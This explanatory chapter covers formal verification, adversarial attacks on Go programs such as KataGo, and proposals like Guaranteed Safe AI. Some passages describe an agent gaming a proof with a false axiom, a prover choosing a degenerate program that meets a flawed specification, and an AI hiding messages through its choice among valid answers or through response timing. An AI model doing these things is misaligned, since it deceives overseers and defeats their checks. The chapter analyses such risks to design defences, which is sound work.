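Random testing of compilers gave a similar result. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs. Every ordinary compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, also produced wrong code at first, but these six errors were in its front end, which the proof didn't yet cover.

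In another CompCert problem, the compiler produced instructions containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The proof's model of the processor had left out this limit. The assembler, which turns such instructions into their final binary form, rejected them, so nobody got a faulty program. The researchers then tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code.

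*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes recent random tests of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs need, so the proof did not cover it. Reid's checkers for the square game depend on the same runtime.

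### Red teams against verified aircraft

The US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software against skilled attackers in its HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a red team, meaning attackers who work for the defender, had six weeks and full access to the source code of a small quadcopter but found no way to take it over.

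In tests on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, the attackers started with control of the part of the onboard computer that ran the camera. seL4 separated this part from the flight controls. The attackers could crash that part but couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight.

Six weeks without a successful attack can't establish a "for all" claim any more than 10,000 games can. The tests do provide evidence about the proof's assumptions, because the attackers faced the real hardware and configuration rather than a model of them. Much of the flight software had no complete proof of its own. The engineers wrote parts of it in languages that prevent common memory errors and relied on seL4 to contain any failure in the rest. Neither measure protects an aircraft from false GPS signals.

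### The property missing from a Wi-Fi proof

A system can fail even when every proved property holds. When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 security standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a secret key. He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) proved that nobody else learns the key and that each side knows who the other is. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) nevertheless describes a successful attack, called KRACK.

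A device encrypts each packet with the key and a packet number, which together produce a string of random-looking bits. The device takes the XOR of these bits and the message. No packet number may ever repeat under the same key, as a small example shows:

```
first message    0101    XOR bits 1100  =  1001
second message   0110    XOR bits 1100  =  1010

1001 XOR 1010  =  0011  =  0101 XOR 0110
```

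An eavesdropper who sees only 1001 and 1010 can calculate the XOR of the two messages without knowing the key. If part of one message is predictable, the eavesdropper can work out the same part of the other.

KRACK made devices install a key they were already using, which set the packet number back to its starting value. The key stayed secret and both sides still knew whom they were talking to, so the theorem remained true. But its model didn't include the moment when a device installs the key. The missing requirement is short enough to write in the temporal logic used for shields:

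```
G( install key k  →  X G( not install key k ) )
```

It requires that a device never install the same key twice. Software updates could enforce this without changing the messages the devices exchange.

### Proofs written by machines

For decades, verification took so much expert work, as in the seL4 project, that it was limited to small programs. AI systems have now begun to write the proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, reported results for 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (roughly, "Hidden Errors in Software", 2026), which is based on a report by Interesting Engineering, Anthropic's model Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which call a library with large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes.

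Claude turned the tests into formal specifications and wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries, don't crash under stated conditions. Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the proofs. They cover the compiled RISC-V code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

The work also exposed hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, a case that random tests would almost never produce.

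The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, include all their library code in a single file, and run in a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. The same library compiled for a phone has different machine code and needs a new proof. Crash-freedom would have mattered for the losing programs in the five-in-a-row tournament, but a crash-free program can still give wrong answers. A Nim program that always takes one object from the first non-empty heap never crashes, but it loses to anyone who knows Bouton's rule. Claude found one logic error, which let users get around a restriction on loading files, but the crash-freedom theorems don't rule out other logic errors.

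Google DeepMind attempted a much richer specification a month later. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified compiled code from libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. The proved properties include forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become secret again after a theft. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain specifications and a description of how Arm's 64-bit processors execute instructions.

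One person reading a hundred lines an hour could get through the trusted lines in about six and a half working weeks. The whole proof would take more than 30 years, but nobody needs to read it because Lean checks it.

The work took four weeks, and people reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* adds that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation gave DeepMind a head start and that the company hasn't disclosed the cost. The four weeks are therefore a poor guide to what a similar project would need.

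The guarantee also covers only part of Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers verified a small program that uses libsignal for two-person conversations, not the entire library. The proofs don't verify the underlying cryptographic functions, as Libnanews' *Signal* notes, so they still depend on assumptions about what an attacker can compute. The theorem about the encryption code also doesn't rule out a leak elsewhere in the app, since it would stay true even if somebody added code that copies messages before they are encrypted.

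Other recent projects give an idea of the scale. *SafeJIT* (2026) verifies an engine that generates machine code while a program runs. Its proofs, for two types of processor, take about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or about 75 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio was 45 to 1 for an earlier version, and the proof grew fastest where the developers added optimisations, so a search program as heavily optimised as Edax would probably need an unusually long proof. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents moved the verified CompCert compiler to Lean in six weeks, although they had the original proof to work from.

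### Checking the proof checker

Nobody reads millions of lines of proof, so we have to trust the program that checks them. In Lean, that program is the kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns what the author typed into a proof term, a derivation with every step written out, and the kernel checks this term. Only the kernel has to be trusted, so the code that constructs the term can be large and full of bugs.

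The kernel may still contain a bug. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The article gives no details, so it is weak evidence about how serious the bug was. But such bugs matter more when AI agents search for proofs, because an agent that tries millions of variations may find a flaw that no mathematician would hit.

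A second kernel, written separately, reduces this risk because a false proof would have to get past both. Lean has several, including one written in Rust and one in Lean itself. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) went further in *Candle* and proved a whole proof assistant sound down to its machine code. They checked that proof with HOL4, so a reader has to trust HOL4 instead.

Anthropic and its partners used a similar pair of checkers in FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a fast checker in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean, which comes with a proof that it accepts only valid claims. The two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code may still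 differ, and that someone has to compare them by hand.

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Suppose an agent has to prove that the Nim program wins from every position, which is false. It could add the axiom "the opponent always resigns on the first turn" and derive the theorem from it through valid steps.

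Two checks expose this trick. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a program called a comparator can test whether the theorem's statement matches one that people wrote beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Claude's Lean proof of that theorem used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed the statement. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) includes such checks in its procedure for accepting proofs, and keeps the agent in an isolated workspace while it searches for proofs.

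### Deciding what to prove

None of these checks can show whether the statement is the right one. The AlphaProof Code researchers put most of their effort into specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes their conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

A shortened specification for the Nim procedure shows why:

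```
requires  the XOR of the heaps is not 0
ensures   the XOR of the heaps is 0
```

The earlier version also required exactly one heap to become smaller and the others to stay the same. Without that requirement, a program that clears the whole table in one move meets the specification, because an empty table has an XOR of 0. A person writing the program and its proof by hand would probably notice the mistake. An automatic system that looks for any program with a valid proof may return the table-clearing program, since it is simpler than the correct one.

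One safeguard is to keep the prover from controlling the specification. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents working on a proof may not change the specifications, axioms or program without a person's approval. According to Xataka, Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired that he doesn't want AI systems to both set the goals and write the proofs, which he compared to taking an exam you wrote yourself.

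Another is to test the specification on programs known to be bad. DeepMind's researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and the system proved the result insecure both times. For Nim, a designer could try the program that clears the table and would find that the shortened specification accepts it. Such a test covers only failures somebody has thought of, so it helps to collect as many as possible. A game program's list could include negative numbers, repeated messages, enormous coordinates and a position that changes between moves.

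## Attacking a player that has no proof

None of the methods so far can give a guarantee for a program that plays Go at full strength. The game is too large to solve, nobody knows a formula or invariant for good play, and the program combines a large neural network with a search. Its designer can only test it by playing games against it.

### What a run of games without a loss shows

Suppose a player loses none of n independent games against opponents drawn at random from some population. If its chance of losing to such an opponent is p, the chance of seeing no losses is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05:

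```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p  ≈  −ln(0.05) / n  ≈  3 / n
```

For 10,000 games this gives the 0.03 per cent mentioned at the start. Repeated games between two programs that never randomise aren't independent, so they count as one.

The bound still doesn't cover an opponent who looks for weaknesses. If one opponent in a million knows a line that always wins, a test against 10,000 random opponents has only about a 1 per cent chance of including such an opponent.

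### Training an attacker

The designer can look for such a line before an opponent does. Once the player's strategy is fixed, a second program can treat its replies as part of the environment and learn by trial and error to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call the learned strategy an approximate best response. Their attacker combines a neural network with a search that uses the player's strategy to predict its replies.

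Whatever the attacker gains is a lower bound on exploitability, because exploitability is the gain of the best possible attacker:

```
exploitability(σ)  ≥  v − u(σ, τ)     for every τ
```

If the attacker gains nothing, the player's true exploitability could still be anything. Take the earlier player who chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. An attacker who tries only rock and scissors breaks even with rock and loses with scissors. The player's exploitability is still 0.1, because an attacker who always played paper would gain an average of 0.1 per game.

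Timbers and colleagues measured how much their attacker misses by testing it on simple poker players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The attacker found 99 per cent of the exploitability of a player that acts at random, but only 69 per cent for one that always calls. An older method, which uses a poker-specific rule of thumb, found 65 per cent for the random player and 99 per cent for the one that always calls. Each attacker missed about a third of a weakness that the other found almost completely, so it makes sense to try several kinds of attacker and keep the highest result.

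In chess, their attacker learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but failed against versions trained at least twice as long. The researchers think the attacker failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Suppose the only way to beat a player is a sequence of ten exact moves, each chosen from thirty options. An attacker that starts with random moves would find it about once in 590 trillion games, and its losses wouldn't show how close it had come. The chess program was still far from unbeatable, since it could beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, only up to level 5.

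An exact calculation is much better where one is possible. In Leduc hold'em, it takes 30 microseconds, while the trained attacker takes 150 seconds and gives only a lower bound.

Attackers can also test more modest specifications, such as that a model only makes legal moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attackers that play legal moves against a move-generating model and try to make it produce an illegal one. One attacker always picks the move most likely to lead to an illegal reply. Comparison with a baseline that moves at random shows how much deliberate search adds to ordinary sampling.

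### Two attacks on KataGo

In Go, two players place stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the positions it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

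Their attackers could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and play, they could also run KataGo's network on any position to see what it would do, but they couldn't see the numbers inside it. Anyone with a copy of the program has this access. To avoid the problem that Timbers and colleagues met in chess, the researchers started each attacker against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win. The attacker's network also learned to predict details such as who would own each point, so it learned even from games it lost.

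The first attack exploits how the game is scored when it ends. The attacker secures one corner and leaves a few stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. The match used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score the board as it stands, so KataGo gets no points for an area that still contains the attacker's stones, and the attacker wins. This attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

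Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them and declare KataGo the winner. Wang and colleagues argue that the result is more than a technicality, because KataGo had trained with these rules, received them as an input, and had its options for human-style play switched off. This seems right, since a claim about a player has to specify the rule variant and KataGo lost under the one it was given. But the attack provides little evidence about KataGo's play under human scoring. The Go exploit that Timbers and colleagues found in their own program depends on scoring in the same way.

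The researchers stopped this attack with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness that has nothing to do with scoring:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones.
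2. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
3. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

The "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 97.3 per cent of games against the original at 4,096 visits. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, or 10 per cent by a later estimate.

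Both attackers play Go badly and lose to human amateurs. They beat KataGo only by leading it into particular mistakes. A ranking based on ordinary matches would put KataGo far above the amateurs and the amateurs above the attackers, so a reader could not tell from it that the attackers beat KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic attack by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs. The trained attacker also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, though it hadn't trained against either program. So a designer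 can't rely on keeping the network secret, because an attack developed on one program may work on another.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to make Go programs resist the cyclic attack. They trained new attackers against each finished defence.

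The first was already part of KataGo's training. Since December 2022, its developer has started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from constructed positions in which a cyclic attack is under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. By the 3/n rule, that attacker's win rate was at most about 6 per cent, but this bound doesn't apply to other attackers. An attacker updated with further training won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

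Attackers also beat later versions of KataGo. One new attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Another won 91 per cent at 512 visits with the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't legally recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such illegal moves. The developer then added positions from both attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the first attacker's win rate fell to 3 per cent and the second won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker from 2023 further, using less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 75 per cent of games.

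The second defence was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final player won about 97 per cent of its training games against the last attacker it had practised on, but after one more round of training, the attacker won 59 per cent of its games against that player at 4,096 visits. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the final player lost 66 per cent of its games against the network it had started from.

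The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against it, but a retrained one won 78 per cent. The type of network is therefore not the main cause of the weakness. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

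| Player | Earlier attacker's wins | New attacker's wins | New attacker's training as a share of the player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

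The last column includes the training of the older attackers that the new ones started from. The vision transformer is the weakest test of the four. It had little training and needed about 32,768 visits to match top human players, and its attacker used more than four times as much computation as it did.

The second defence also shows why a failed attack is weak evidence that a player is safe. Tseng and colleagues trained two other attackers against the same final player. Both stopped improving, and at 4,096 visits they won only 4 and 5 per cent of games. A designer who had tried only those two might have concluded that the player was nearly safe, although a third attacker wins most of its games. Training an attacker until it stops improving isn't a reliable test either, because the original cyclic attacker improved little for a few hundred days of processor time before it suddenly found a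 working strategy.

### Whether more search or better training would be enough

KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack show that high average strength doesn't guarantee a minimum result against a determined opponent. KataGo is far stronger than any human, and Go should be an easy game to play robustly because its rules are exact and an opponent can only make legal moves. Yet KataGo couldn't avoid the attack, while an amateur who knows about it can do so almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates may not carry over to other games.

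One reply is that KataGo just needs to search more. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, suggests that some of the newer attacks delay the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. If so, a deeper search should help, and it does. With sixteen times as many visits, the best attacker's win rate fell from 75 to 56 per cent against the May 2024 network, and from 59 to 42 per cent against the player from the arms race. Eight times as many visits almost eliminated the wins of the two attackers that stalled, which had won 81 and 91 per cent of their games at 512 visits.

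But the amount of search needed depends on the attacker, and the designer can't know what attackers other people will train. The cyclic attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer.

Better training is the more promising reply. Defending against a known attack takes little compute. In the arms race, training the player took 282 days of processor time, and training the attackers took 5,114. A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says that KataGo may have one or two faults that training can remove, or there may always be another exploit. The evidence is mixed. Most of the reliable new attacks are cyclic, which suggests a single fault that is hard to remove. But the network keeps failing on variants that a human would see as the same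 trick, and the gift attack is a different trick.

Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, so that a player can train against many more of them. They also suggest training methods that don't rely on one program playing itself, including the family of regret-based methods used to build Cepheus. Another idea is a player that keeps learning while people use it, so that attackers have no fixed target. Each update would also make earlier test results out of date, because those tests were run on a previous version of the player.

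Until one of these works, the designer can at least report how much computation it takes to train an attacker. Tseng and colleagues define a player's training-compute robustness as the least computation anyone needs to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Any successful attack sets an upper limit on this number, and a more efficient method may lower that limit. The number applies only to the first person to find the attack. Pelrine has reproduced several of the newer attacks by hand, and someone who learns them from published games needs no training computation.

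## Whether the guarantees extend beyond narrow domains

Nobody can prove much about how well a program plays Go, even though the rules are exact. A power grid controller or an AI system that designs medicines acts in a world for which we have no exact rules. Some researchers believe proofs can still protect people from powerful AI systems in such settings, while others expect the method to fail for the risks that matter most.

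### A gatekeeper between the AI system and the world

The best-known proposal is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in a 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In it, a world model predicts what an AI system's output would do to the world, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier uses the model to check the output against the specification. In a similar 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, the AI system must supply a proof that its solution is safe, and a simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before the solution can take effect.

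A gatekeeper is much like a shield on a player, since neither requires proving anything about the AI system itself. But the shield for the pursuer on a line needed a model with only seven distances, while a gatekeeper for a power grid needs a model of the grid, which is much more complex.

Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme in this area, defends the proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She limits it to fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Her opponent model includes AI systems that could copy themselves to other computers or manipulate people. It excludes systems that could discover new laws of physics by computation alone, since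 these might do things the world model rules out.

### Whether the model can be good enough

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, objects that any proof will be about a simplified model, not the world itself. His example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing. Engineers had verified that the rover's onboard software was free of certain design errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, and a defective transistor could still have ruined it.

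Ammann replies that a model can be inexact and still support a guarantee, as long as the truth always lies within the model's bounds. Suppose an AI system heats a tank that must stay below 50 degrees. The thermometer reads 40 but may be wrong by 1 degree, and engineers know only that the heater adds between 0 and 2 degrees a minute. After four minutes the tank is at most 41 + 8 = 49 degrees, so the gatekeeper allows four minutes of heating. It blocks five, because the tank could reach 51.

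Ammann can also use the tank to answer another of Dickson's objections, that a proof would need complete data about the starting conditions. A range of starting temperatures is enough here, but it wouldn't be in a system that magnifies small differences. If an error of 0.001 degrees doubled every minute, it would exceed 16 degrees after 14 minutes. A thermometer a thousand times more accurate would delay that by only about ten minutes. The reply therefore works only because Ammann excludes chaotic systems.

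The proof can't show that the bounds are right, just as it couldn't for the other aircraft's top speed in the drone example. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, where three extra springs stood in for the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but she acknowledges that the simulation's error has no certified limit. The robot shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that the model's bounds always hold. The perception contract for the landing aircraft had the same weakness, since some of the sampled readings fell outside its error band.

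In a comment on Ammann's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the position paper, called it "risible" to claim that bounds of this kind can be both correct and useful. Correct bounds are easy to find, such as "the tank is between absolute zero and a million degrees", but a gatekeeper that relied on that one would never allow any heating. It's unclear how loose the bounds would become for something as complicated as a national grid. A working example would do more to settle this than further argument, and Hatfield-Dodds says he would love to see one.

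### Backup controllers and short guarantees

Dickson also expects any guarantee about the physical world to hold only for short periods. Ammann answers with a design that pairs an advanced, unverified controller with a simple one that can always bring the system back to safety.

Suppose an AI system flies the earlier drone, which can land safely if it starts landing while the other aircraft is at least 750 metres away. The drone flies at no more than 20 metres a second and the other aircraft at no more than 60, so the distance shrinks by at most 80 metres a second. Every second, a small program calculates how close the two could be two seconds later. It leaves the AI system in control only while the distance is at least 750 + 160 = 910 metres. Otherwise, the simple controller lands the drone. Each check covers only two seconds, but the drone stays safe for as long as the checks continue.

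The design needs a backup that is always safe. A drone can land, but switching off a power grid isn't safe, because hospitals and water pumps depend on it.

Ammann would also have a monitor compare the model with what happens, and switch to the backup if the two don't match. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Calling it pointless goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on a model is more useful if something checks the model. But he has a point about the name, since "guaranteed safe" suggests an unconditional promise.

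*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a list of research priorities that more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed at a conference. It describes formal verification as a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

### Deciding what counts as harm

A gatekeeper also needs a definition of harm. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order, which could produce a dangerous virus. Dickson doubts that anyone can build one that is provably safe, because predicting what a new virus does to people seems to require simulating a human body.

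Ammann suggests a cruder test. A program would compare every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It still requires reliable predictions about proteins, and it covers only infection. DNA can do harm in other ways, such as by carrying the gene for a toxin.

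Omohundro replied in a comment on the same post that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would block everything else. A proof is realistic here because it doesn't have to cover the biology, and comparing a sequence with a list is as exact as checking a move in Nim. But the proof would show only that the machine keeps to the list. The board would still have to judge whether the listed sequences are safe.

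Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular machine, but accepts that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

An AI system could also hide a message in an answer that meets the specification. If a task has 1,024 acceptable answers, the choice among them can carry 10 bits, and a hundred such tasks can carry 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI system can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. In Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, for example, only one opening move wins, so a program that must make a winning move has no choice. But most useful work, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, has many acceptable results. One commenter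 asked what share of economically valuable work the method could cover. Another pointed out that an AI system might also send a message through the time it takes to answer.

### What carries over from narrow domains

A specification can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and it doesn't have to mention hacking to do so. Suppose someone proves that the Nim program's machine code makes a winning move whenever one exists, whatever messages arrive. If a message let an opponent run their own code inside the program, the opponent could make the program play a losing move. That would violate the specification, so the proof rules out every such message.

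This argument applies to large systems as well as small ones, but only if the proof covers the code that the attack would exploit. A proof about the strategy alone isn't enough. The argument also doesn't rule out attacks that leave the program's moves unchanged, such as learning secrets from its timing.

It is much harder to prove that a program won't harm other systems. A software agent may send only permitted requests and still trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of that database and of everything else the agent can reach.

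| Feature of a narrow domain | In Nim | In a wider system | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact interface | A heap and a number | A fixed set of commands that the gatekeeper accepts | Yes, if nothing can bypass the gatekeeper |
| Small component | The XOR rule | The gatekeeper and the backup controller | Yes, but not to the AI system itself |
| Checkable output | A move that leaves an XOR of 0 | A program or design that comes with a proof | For some tasks |
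| Complete rules | A few sentences | Bounds that engineers have to measure | No |
| Complete list of the opponent's actions | Ten replies to the opening move | Whatever people or other AI systems may try | Only for actions that pass through the interface |

Designers can sometimes turn part of what a network has learned into a small component, as VIPER does with decision trees. Song and colleagues compare this with a physicist, who can write a program that steers a rocket but not one that recognises her mother the way she does. The proof will probably not cover skills that nobody can write as a short program.

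### Two claims that complete verification is impossible

Some researchers argue that the limits are logical as well as practical. NIST, the US standards institute, announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests.

The proof, by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a 1974 theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the shortest program that prints a given text. A million zeros need only a short program, while a million random digits need one about as long as the digits themselves. The argument runs as follows:

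1. Suppose a checker can prove, for some forbidden prompt, that no program of a million bits or fewer prints it.
2. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds such a proof, and then prints the prompt.
3. This program contains the number one million, which takes 20 bits, and some fixed code. If the code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has 10,020.
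4. A program of 10,020 bits therefore prints the prompt, which contradicts the proof. So the checker can't have such a proof for any forbidden prompt.

This shows that a checker can't prove that a prompt is very complex. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any policy, but that doesn't follow, because a filter only has to decide whether to block a prompt, not how complex it is. For example, a policy might forbid every prompt containing the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts break this policy, some of them extremely complex, so the theorem applies. But a program that searches for the word blocks all of them and nothing else.

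Vassilev also has a version for prompts of limited length. A complete list of forbidden prompts would settle every such case in principle, but there are too many possible prompts for this to be practical. With just 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 prompts of 100 characters.

Vassilev's conclusion may well be true of today's chatbots, but for reasons that don't depend on the theorem. Real policies concern what a prompt means, and attackers can disguise the meaning with metaphors, role play or pictures made of typed characters. His advice in the NIST announcement is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This is sensible whether or not a perfect filter is possible.

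Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work. Hasan writes each input to an AI system, together with the output and the policy, as a string of bits. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. He assumes that, at infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of strings comply with the policy, so some compliant strings are very complex. He then proves that no sound verifier can show that a string complies and has a complexity above some limit. He concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant behaviour.

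Nim provides a counterexample to that conclusion. Suppose each heap has 0 to 15 objects, so that a table can be written as four bits per heap, and a table is compliant if the XOR of its heaps is 0. Exactly one table in 16 complies, however many heaps there are, so Hasan's assumption holds. Most compliant tables with a million heaps are too irregular for any short program to print, and no verifier can prove that any particular table is this irregular. But a program can compute the XOR of any compliant table and so certify that it complies.

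The conclusion does hold for some policies, such as "this program never crashes". Logicians have long known that no sound verifier can prove this for every program that never crashes. But engineers can choose to write programs that a verifier can prove crash-free, and Omohundro makes the same point about designing systems for safety.

Hasan recommends that every output carry its own certificate. This is good advice, but an output can't have a certificate unless the verifier has a proof that it complies, so the advice helps only in cases that his conclusion doesn't rule out.

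Neither result conflicts with the proofs about games. A claim about one strategy in one finite game has finitely many cases, so a program can in principle check them all. Even in a game with infinitely many starting positions, one argument may cover every case, as Bouton's does. At most, the two results show that a given verifier will fail to prove some true statements, which doesn't cast doubt on any proof it has found.

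### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists its funding as £59 million. Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser.

ARIA's programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI has also advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building open-source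 tools that any AI agent can use to write models and proofs.

ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications, although existing projects will run to their scheduled end. Researchers on one of them have interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, and they are working with companies to test possible uses. Eight new projects will share £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices.

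ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, and doesn't say that physical systems proved too hard to model. Still, the programme has moved towards the area where its critics had the fewest doubts. Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs long before it could help with modelling the world. The software proofs of 2026 support the first part of that prediction, but they provide little evidence about modelling the world, because processors, unlike supply chains, have exact documentation.

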